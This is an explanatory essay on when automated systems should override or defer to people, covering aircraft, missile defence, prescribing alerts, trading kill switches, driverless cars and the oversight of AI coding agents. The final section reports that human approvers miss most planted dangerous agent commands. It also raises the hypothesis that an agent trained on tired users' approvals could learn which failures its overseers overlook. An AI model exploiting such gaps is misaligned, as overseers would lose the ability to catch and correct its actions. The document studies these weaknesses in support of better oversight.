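
In some emergencies, the machine should act without waiting for human approval. The US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could still avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times gravity and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a dive. The system pulled the aircraft out while his instructor was still shouting at him over the radio.

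In the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reported that the system had saved at least ten aircraft. Some of the pilots might have pulled up in time by themselves, but an unconscious pilot could not have.

The system acts so late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above avoiding collisions. If the system pulled up three seconds earlier, it would interrupt many safe manoeuvres, and pilots would probably switch it off. Waiting also gives it better evidence that the pilot needs help, because a pilot who knew the ground was close would normally have reacted already. The pilot can still cancel a recovery by pressing a paddle on the stick. An unconscious pilot can't press it, so the override is available mainly to pilots who can judge whether they need it.

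### Confirming a target

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles on radar, classifies them and can fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Army guidance favoured the automatic mode because there is very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. But according to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the war's friendly-fire incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a misidentified target.

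These operators had the last word, and it didn't help. Their training had consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged them to trust it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) add in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. The operators lacked a good second source. It is hard to overrule a machine when you have less than a minute to check a doubtful display and only the same system's other displays to check it against.

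Putting more weight on human judgement doesn't solve this problem by itself. The US Navy's Aegis system has similar functions, but the Navy trains several sailors to identify each target and warns them that parts of the system can fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian one.

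Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes people make because of an unreasonable workload, or because they had no time to verify anything, shouldn't count as automation bias. If so, operators in that position need more time or better information, and more training in scepticism would do little for them.

### A near-absolute block on a prescription

Doctors usually have more time, and hospitals have tried both soft and hard limits on prescribing. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. An ordinary alert is a soft limit that a doctor can dismiss with a click or a short reason. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either blocks the action completely or lets the user continue only if a third party overrides it.

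Doctors dismiss most ordinary alerts. The meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) puts the average override rate for drug interaction alerts at 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

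Many alerts are unnecessary, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. At one large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood-thinning treatments caused half of all the alerts. But in the studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews, the share of drug-interaction overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

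Strom and colleagues tested a much harder limit in a randomised trial published in 2010, which *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take both. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In one group, the software refused to process an order for the second drug. Clinicians could get around the block by phoning the pharmacist or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned to warn them, which was the existing practice.

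After 57% of the 194 hard-stop alerts, clinicians did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. In the other group, the same was true of 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered an alert. At that rate, about 26 of the 194 orders would have stopped anyway, so the block seems to have prevented about 85 more. Its effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

But four patients in the hard-stop group did not get drugs they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no specific clot or infection that the delays could have caused. Even so, the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early, after about six months. The same board had questioned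 whether it was ethical to withhold the new alert from the other group.

The results don't show whether the block did more good than harm. The alerts in the hard-stop group involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 of them had a delay. Nobody had counted how many patients bled because they received both drugs, and Strom and Schinnar write that counting them would require another review of the records. The ethics board could see the delays, but patients' files couldn't show the bleeding that the block prevented.

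The block also depended on somebody following up. The software stopped the order but did not ensure that the patient got a substitute or that the doctor phoned the pharmacy. A version that alerted a pharmacist after an hour without a decision might have kept most of the benefit and avoided a three-day delay.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial markets have their own hard limits. A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. In the US, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. A kill switch applies to a single firm, canceling its open orders and blocking new ones.

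On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $170,000 a second. Staff had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed an eighth. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a signal meant for the new software activated an old, unused program on that server. The old program no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Knight made about four million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

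The market-wide circuit breaker did not stop this, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others and the market as a whole barely moved. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because they were not designed as alerts.

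The staff then made things worse. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, so the same signals now activated the old program on all eight. Someone who has the authority to intervene but misunderstands the fault can spread it. A kill switch avoids this risk because nobody has to diagnose the fault before using it. Staff only need to know that the firm is trading far more than it should, and a program can check that automatically.

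Stopping is not always harmless, however. Knight would still have held billions of dollars of unwanted shares after a stop, although far fewer if the stop had come in the first minute. Circuit breakers can also encourage the panic they are meant to interrupt. In January 2016, China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them twice in the first four days, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt. The regulator suspended it within the week.

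### Time, information and reversibility

People can use the last word only if they have enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. Boeing allowed about four seconds for this. The F-16 student who fainted could not act while unconscious. The designer has to decide whether the machine should act alone or do nothing when a person can't act in time.

That depends on how sure the machine is and on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, A the harm of acting when it isn't, and W the harm of waiting when it is. The machine should act if

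q × W > (1 − q) × A

or, rearranged, if

q > A / (A + W)

If losing an F-16 is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up, the system should pull up once the chance of a crash exceeds about 0.1% and waiting would make recovery impossible. For a missile system, shooting down a friendly aircraft may be about as bad as letting an enemy missile through. Firing is then justified only if q, the probability that the target is an enemy missile, is above 50%. If shooting down the friendly aircraft is nine times as bad, q must be above 90%.

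Reversible actions have a low A, because somebody can correct them afterwards. But a series of them may add up to something nobody can reverse. A pilot could undo one push from MCAS, but not 20 in a row with the ground approaching. Knight could have sold the shares from one mistaken order at a small loss. One day without warfarin may do no harm, but the risk of a clot grows with each further day. Designers should therefore limit how often a machine can repeat an action without approval, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS.

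| Situation | Time for a person to act | Who has better information | Can the action be undone? | Who should have the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 about to hit the ground | Almost none | Machine | Yes | Machine, but the pilot can cancel |
| Tail movement based on one sensor | Seconds | Pilots, once they look outside or compare instruments | Yes, at first | Pilots |
| Possible enemy missile | Under a minute | Often neither | No | A person with a second source, if there is time to consult it |
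| Dangerous drug combination | Hours | Doctor on the patient, software on the drugs | Partly | Doctor, after a second opinion |
| Runaway trading program | Seconds to minutes | Machine on the amounts, staff on the cause | At a growing loss | Machine to stop, staff to restart |

In these cases, the machine should act alone when a person would be too slow, the machine's information is good and the action is easy to undo. When a person has time and knows something relevant that the machine doesn't, the person should decide. If the action is irreversible and neither has good information, neither should have full discretion, and the designer should try to allow more time or add another source of information.

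Missile defence is the hardest of these cases for the rule, because holding fire can also kill people. A commander who knows that friendly aircraft are nearby can require confirmation from another radar before the system fires, except at targets that could only be ballistic missiles. This deliberate limit would still let the system respond quickly to ballistic missiles, the threat that justifies its speed.

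The human and the program can also each have the last word on a different decision, one on stopping and the other on starting. In the trading example, the program can halt orders, but only a person can resume them. This works wherever stopping is safe, as it is for a train or a radiation beam. In an aircraft, switching off the automation means the crew has to fly manually, so they need to be ready to take over.

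### What makes an override usable

The 737 MAX had an override that worked on paper, and so did the Patriot. These cases suggest five requirements:

| An override should be | Where this was missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The MAX manual did not describe MCAS, and no message told the Air France crew that the airspeeds disagreed | Show what the automation is doing and which input it has rejected |
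| Quick | The MAX crews had to find the right checklist, flip two switches and turn a wheel by hand | Use the movement a person would make anyway, such as pulling back |
| Practised | The Air France co-pilots had not flown by hand at high altitude | Train people for the handover under realistic conditions |
| Independent of the failed part | Patriot operators checked the system's classification on its own displays | Provide a separate sensor, display or power supply |
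| Able to lead to a safe state | Cutting power to the MAX's tail left it in a dangerous position that the crew could hardly change | Return the system to a stable condition before handing over |

Making an override quick can conflict with making people use it carefully. Doctors can dismiss ordinary drug alerts in a second, and they dismiss most of them. In the Philadelphia trial, requiring a phone call stopped many orders but also delayed treatment. An override can reasonably require a reason or a colleague's agreement when there are hours to decide, but when there are seconds, it should require only force or a single distinct movement that nobody makes by accident.

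It is also difficult to make an override fully independent. Each of the two Air France co-pilots had a side-stick and could take priority over the other by pressing a button. At 2:11:37, the more experienced one took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately. Neither announced it. A second person is therefore an independent override only if both people know who is in control.

Designers also need to measure how long an override takes with ordinary operators who don't know what is about to fail. BEA points out that Air France's simulator exercises followed a known scenario, so pilots never had to cope with being startled. A crew that has just read the checklist may find the right switch in three seconds, but a surprised crew with several alarms sounding may need longer.

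## When is it worth giving up performance to keep people able to step in?

People are more likely to use an override well if they regularly do the work themselves. But if the machine is better at that work, giving some of it back to people makes some decisions worse. Some researchers think designers should accept those worse decisions and limit automation until it can work without people.

### The cliff-edge principle

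As technology improves, designers usually take tasks away from people one at a time. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, describe a different approach, the "cliff-edge" principle, in which a person stays in control until the machine can do the whole task with "perfect reliability", and the machine then takes over all at once. They expect automated driving to take several decades to reach that reliability.

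Their reason is that partial automation fails because people come to depend on a machine that still requires human involvement, as Bainbridge warned. Their article reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment.

The principle has exceptions. Traction control in a car handles a small task that drivers hardly think about, and some fighter jets can't fly without a computer. Young and Stanton also accept safety systems that stay in the background until someone needs them. They object to machines that take over part of a task people do consciously and leave those people to supervise.

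One proposal is to use automation technology to inform people until full automation is possible. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Part of the case for it was that over a quarter of road collisions are rear-end collisions, which suggests that drivers are poor at judging how fast they are closing on another car. The same sensors could display the gap or warn that it is shrinking, and leave the braking to the driver, who would still be in control if the display failed. Better brake lights might even be enough. However, drivers may offset the benefit of better information by taking more risks, a problem that Stanton raised in an earlier study of systems that improve drivers' vision.

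### A machine that keeps quiet

Young and Stanton trace their principle to a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In an earlier version, *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Norman argued that automation had reached an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over people's work but could not handle every abnormal situation, so he argued that designers should make it either less or more intelligent.

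Norman's main complaint, though, was that automation gave crews too little feedback. Before the China Airlines 747 went into its dive in 1985, one engine had slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew until it reached its limit. On another flight, a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft, and again the autopilot compensated. The crew discovered the leak because the second officer noticed an odd fuel reading. Norman thought a co-pilot flying by hand would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

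Norman also described a commuter aircraft that crashed in 1979 because the first officer didn't realise that the captain was incapacitated. No automation was involved, and Norman concluded that the underlying problem was a lack of feedback. He argued that automation was "not powerful enough", because commenting at the right moment without becoming a nuisance takes more intelligence than flying level. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build automation that could do this.

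His view of the problem matches the cliff-edge principle, but his solution differs somewhat. If the middle ground is dangerous because the machine doesn't report its difficulties, having it report them could make supervision workable. But better reporting may not be enough if people stop expecting to have to act.

### Drivers who look and still crash

Partly automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, are a good test of whether people can still step in. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers and highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the driver had to avoid. Although drivers were told the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed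 while looking at the object.

Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, presumably because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They could see the danger but did not understand that they had to act. The 28% comes from a staged surprise, and some drivers may have thought a bag was harmless, so it doesn't predict how often this happens on real roads. The result does suggest that where drivers look is a poor test of whether they are ready to take over. In a simulator, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers reacted to hazards later in hands-off driving, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove manually.

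Evidence on drivers' everyday behaviour is more mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. With partial automation, drivers looked away from the road about half a standard deviation more (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). Their mental workload was no lower overall, so supervising seems to be about as demanding as driving. In simulators, drivers also did more side tasks such as texting, but on real roads the difference was small and not statistically significant. The results on side tasks and workload showed signs of publication bias, but those on where drivers looked did not.

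Crash records show little benefit from partial automation. Work Truck, a trade magazine, reports that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but partial automation brought no further reduction. According to Automotive Fleet, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared police-reported crashes of BMW and Nissan cars in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. Nissans with partial automation had fewer of the relevant crashes on motorways, but also on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it, so something else, such as who buys these cars, may explain the difference. The president of IIHS (2024) described partial automation as a convenience, like power windows or heated seats, rather than a safety technology.

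These records only partly fit the cliff-edge principle. Emergency braking works in the background, so its success supports the exception for such systems. But if supervised automation were as harmful as the principle suggests, cars with it should crash more, and these studies don't show that.

Driverless cars provide some evidence for automating fully rather than keeping a human driver ready to take over. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. The Waymo cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would report to the police, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The researchers judged from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The comparison excludes motorways and covers only Waymo, because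 other companies publish little or no mileage data.

These cars still crash, and they sometimes need help from remote staff, as the San Francisco power cut showed. But on this evidence they are already safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate. It therefore seems reasonable to drop the demand for perfect reliability and keep the rest of the principle, which is not to rely on a supervisor who probably won't be ready.

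### What waiting costs

The main objection to holding automation back is that people die in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of US road deaths by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. They ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them. Two of the scenarios show how:

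| | Introduce early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is about 520,000 lives. Much of it depends on the assumption that self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early scenario, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the cautious policy allows any on sale. If developers could learn as much from test fleets, or by recording data while people drive, the wait would be shorter and fewer people would die because of it. RAND says the model works out what follows from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Kalra's husband was a co-founder of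 a self-driving vehicle company, which RAND says had no influence on the work.

The model also leaves out public reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the best time to deploy self-driving cars was probably somewhere between "slightly better than average" and "nearly perfect". The warning has partly come true. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes, one of an Uber test car and one of a Cruise car, that were enough to shut down those companies' programmes.

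In *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers* (2015), Norman wrote that he had long argued for introducing automated cars slowly but now favored introducing them early, because phones and dashboard screens were making human drivers worse. Over 30,000 people a year were dying on US roads, and he argued that even if automated cars killed 10,000 to 20,000, that would be a huge improvement.

Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may not account for the mistakes people make because of automation. They add that using the technology to inform drivers would bring some of the benefit without those mistakes, but they don't estimate how many lives this would save.

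The reply is a stronger argument against partly automated cars than against driverless ones. A car that would be 10% safer with an alert supervisor may be no safer with a typical one, in which case little is lost by delaying it. A driverless car that crashes less than people do doesn't depend on a supervisor's attention, and every year of delay means more people die in crashes.

### A break-even calculation

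A similar trade-off applies to decisions about individual cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital reads 100,000 scans a year. It uses the X-ray program for 90,000 of them and has its radiologists read the other 10,000 without it to stay in practice. If the radiologists' error rate on those 10,000 scans is one percentage point higher than it would be with the program, the hospital makes 100 extra errors a year.

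Suppose that during the year an update makes the program misread 2,000 scans. Radiologists who have kept in practice catch 70% of these errors, and those who haven't catch 20%. Restraint then prevents 2,000 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 1,000 errors, for a net gain of 900. Restraint would break even if the failure affected 200 scans, since 200 × 0.5 is 100.

The failure may not happen, however. If q is its probability, N the number of cases it affects, s₁ and s₀ the shares of errors that practised and unpractised staff catch, and C the number of extra errors that restraint causes, restraint is worthwhile on average when

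q × N × (s₁ − s₀) > C

The table shows the average net number of errors that restraint prevents for different values of q and N. A negative number means that restraint causes more errors than it prevents.

| Scans affected by the failure | Certain to happen | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −90 | −99 |
| 2,000 | 900 | 0 | −90 |
| 20,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 0 |

The result also depends on how much practice helps. If practised radiologists caught only 40% of the errors, the failure would have to affect 500 scans for restraint to break even. If practice made no difference, restraint would never be worthwhile. Practice does not always help. For example, training with missed alarms did not help Bahner's students with a wrong diagnosis.

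The example assumes that nobody stops the failure. Suppose instead that the hospital collects reports of errors and switches the program off after 20. Unpractised radiologists would reach 20 reports after about 100 misread scans, having missed 80, while practised radiologists would reach 20 after about 29, having missed nine. Keeping radiologists in practice would then prevent about 71 errors, fewer than the 100 it causes. A reporting system could therefore be more worthwhile than practice, provided that staff catch at least some of the errors and somebody notices the pattern.

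Of the inputs, C is the easiest to measure, because the hospital can choose at random which scans the radiologists read alone and compare the results. The catch rates are harder to measure because real failures are rare and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The Polish colonoscopy study measured how doctors performed without software, but it did not measure how many of the software's mistakes they caught. Even basic facts about use can be missing, as when Cicchino could not tell whether partial automation was switched on when a car crashed.

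The probability of a large failure is the hardest to estimate. Five years without one don't show that the probability is low, because even a program with a 45% chance of failing each year would have about a 5% chance of five good years. In the example, restraint breaks even at a 10% chance of a 2,000-scan failure, and five good years can't show whether the true figure is above or below that. A hospital can still work out how likely a failure would have to be for restraint to be worthwhile, and ask its engineers whether that is plausible.

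### When many institutions use the same model

Suppose 50 hospitals each have a 10% chance a year of a failure that makes 2,000 scans wrong. If they use separate programs that fail independently, about five hospitals have a failure in a typical year, and 10,000 scans are wrong. If they all use the same program and it fails everywhere at once, most years have no failures, but about one year in ten has 100,000 wrong scans. Both arrangements average 10,000 wrong scans a year over the long run, so a calculation based on averages won't show any difference.

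The shared failure is still likely to do more harm. When five hospitals are in trouble, the other 45 can lend them radiologists or take some of their patients, which is impossible when all 50 are in trouble. A second opinion from another hospital is also worth less if it comes from the same program. Likewise, someone wrongly refused a loan by one bank can normally try another, but that doesn't help if every bank uses the same faulty score. In *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers*, Norman similarly expected that closely linked automated cars might have fewer accidents, but with more vehicles in each.

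Sharing a model has advantages too. Fifty hospitals that pool their reports would notice a fault much sooner than one hospital, and a single correction would fix it everywhere. They could also afford more testing together than separately.

A hospital that keeps its radiologists in practice may discover a fault in the program and warn the other 49 hospitals that use it. If it counts only the benefit to its own patients, it will underestimate the value of limiting its use of the program. The hospitals could share the cost by paying a few of them to read more scans without the program. That might be enough to detect a fault, but the others would still lack practised staff to read scans while the program was off.

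### May a hospital give one patient a worse reading to protect another?

Even if restraint prevents more errors than it causes, it harms different patients from the ones it helps. In the example, about 100 people get a wrong reading that the program's help would have prevented, and the people who benefit come later.

One defence of the policy is that it improves everybody's odds. Before anyone knows whose scan the radiologist will read alone, the policy adds one in 1,000 to each patient's risk of a wrong reading. If a 2,000-scan failure is certain, it also lowers that risk by one in 100. If the chance of failure is only 10%, the two effects cancel out and the defence no longer works. The defence also requires the hospital to spread the burden fairly, for instance by choosing scans at random instead of always taking them from the night shift or one poor district. Hospitals already accept something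 similar when they let trainees operate under supervision, because otherwise there would be no experienced surgeons later.

The objection is that a doctor has a duty to the patient in front of her. If a hospital switched off helpful software to keep its staff in practice, it would be hard to justify that to a woman whose tumour was missed. She may never benefit from the policy herself, particularly if she visits only once. A defendant at a bail hearing may not benefit either, and could spend weeks in jail so that judges keep their skills.

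But patients harmed by a later failure also have a claim on the hospital that let its staff's skills decline. They are easier to overlook because nobody can name them yet, much like any patients whom the block in the Philadelphia prescribing trial saved from bleeding. Early driverless cars raise the same issue, because a pedestrian hit by one never agreed to help it improve, whereas a passenger chose to ride in it.

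Disclosure answers only part of the objection. A hospital that tells patients it reads some scans without the program is honest, but patients with no alternative still bear the risk. Asking for consent gives patients a choice, but shifts the risk to those who don't refuse. If half refuse and the hospital still needs to read 10,000 scans unaided, the chance of an unaided reading rises from 10% to 20% for the rest, who may not have understood the form. Someone who urgently needs a welfare payment is also in a poor position to refuse.

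Practising on old scans with known answers avoids the problem, because no patient is waiting for the result. At two minutes each, 10,000 scans would take about 333 hours. Radiologists might need fewer scans, because they would learn immediately whether they were right. But people may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake, and a hotline call or a bail hearing is harder to reproduce than an X-ray.

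Radiologists can also practise on real scans by reading them before they see the program's answer, and the patient still gets the program's help. For ordinary scans, this removes most of the ethical dispute, and the main remaining drawback is the extra reading time. It doesn't work when there is no time for a second look, as in an emergency or while driving.

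## What changes when the system is an AI agent?

A radiologist who checks the X-ray program looks at one finished reading per scan. The supervisor of an AI agent has much more to check. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Once the agent has a goal, it picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, and it may repeat this hundreds of times before it reports back. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a website might find that it has read 40 files, changed six, installed a program and contacted two outside services. Any of these steps could do damage. Almost half of the agent actions Anthropic studied were in software engineering, so much of the evidence comes from programmers.

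### Why approving every action fails

Coding agents have usually asked the user to approve any action that might be risky. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can do little harm. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user with a request for approval. An automated reviewer refused seven of them. If the reviewer was right, a person doing the same job would have had to find about one bad request in 100, and at 30 seconds per request would have spent six hours reviewing.

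*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

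An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was announcing this check as its new default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

The testers would have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and testers refused six of those, or 5%. Of the 937 commands it blocked, they refused 137, or 15%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. As with other redundant channels, testers were more likely to approve a harmful command when the check had also missed it.

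Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a method, and an AI model graded the harm.

### What users do instead

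Many users stop approving actions one by one. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with the word "python" in advance, which lets an agent run almost anything. A system that interrupts people too often can protect them less than one that interrupts them less often, because they switch it off.

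Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping). Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says, based on the same figures, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their rate is nearly double that of new users, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

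The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic lists five reasons, and none is that the agent was about to cause harm. The interruptions show that people steer their projects, but they are weak evidence that those people would catch a dangerous command. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

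Users are less involved when tasks are more complex. Anthropic estimates that a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking is a form of abstention, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

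### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent has to pursue their own goal and judge the agent's actions at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so the person starts approving out of habit. They also gradually lose the skills needed to notice mistakes, as Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

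Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will lead the agent to write more of them, and users will examine its work even less. An agent could also learn which failures its users tend to overlook.

Some parts of this argument have better support than others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention fades within a session. The claim about lost skills relies on research into other kinds of automation, studies of tasks such as writing essays with a language model, and programmers' own accounts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which would give a slow loss of skill time to develop, but nobody seems to have measured such a loss in people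 who supervise agents. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, since Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that flatter them, but they cite no case where training on tired users' approvals made an agent harder to oversee.

Their paper is a position paper and doesn't test its proposed remedies. The evidence for them comes mostly from other settings:

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
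|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Users write down their own decision before seeing the agent's | Similar steps reduced over-reliance in an experiment, but people disliked them |
| Better choice of what to review | Users review a whole plan or a finished batch of work | Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests |
| Monitoring the overseer | The employer plants known errors, or checks whether reviews are getting shorter | Airport screeners' scores on planted weapons predicted how they did in covert tests |
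| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without the agent | Ten minutes of manual monitoring helped people notice failures in a flight simulation |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | A second person takes over a long session | Testers got worse as sessions went on, but Anthropic did not test whether a break helps |
| Better-designed roles | The reviewer gains nothing from approving | Mainly argument, based on conditions for effective oversight by Sterz and others |

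The figures on plans are encouraging because they come from people using a real agent. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they keep working when that judgement gets worse.

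Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, but a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem, but users need attention to evaluate an explanation, and a wrong one can increase their trust. The third is that developers will make agents so reliable in following people's intentions that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the ratings of worn-out users could make matters worse.

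The reply about search engines is only partly convincing. People may never get good at reading hundreds of requests, but they could adapt by leaving routine checks to software and making fewer decisions themselves. Mitchell and colleagues don't reject this, since they include automated checks among their remedies.

### Giving people fewer decisions

The number of decisions left to a person depends heavily on which actions need approval:

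| What a person approves | Requests per 10,000 actions | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 83 hours |
| Every action outside the sandbox | 720 | 6 hours |
| Every irreversible action | 80 | 40 minutes |
| Only cases the automated reviewer sends back | 3 | 90 seconds |

The third row uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the 720 and the 3 are from OpenAI's snapshot, so the comparison is rough.

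Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It describes continuous human oversight of everything agents do as impractical at scale. The government presented the framework at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

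The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, a person approves every step. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA bases these levels on the work of Feng and colleagues, who argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and needn't increase it whenever the agent becomes more capable.

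A checkpoint works only if someone can recognise the dangerous action in advance. Uploading code, for example, is routine if it goes to a company's private store but a leak if it goes to a public site. A series of small, reversible actions can also add up to serious harm, as Knight Capital's orders did. Even 80 requests may be too many for one session, given how Anthropic's testers performed after 50. People might pay more attention if they knew every request was important, but the experiment didn't test that.

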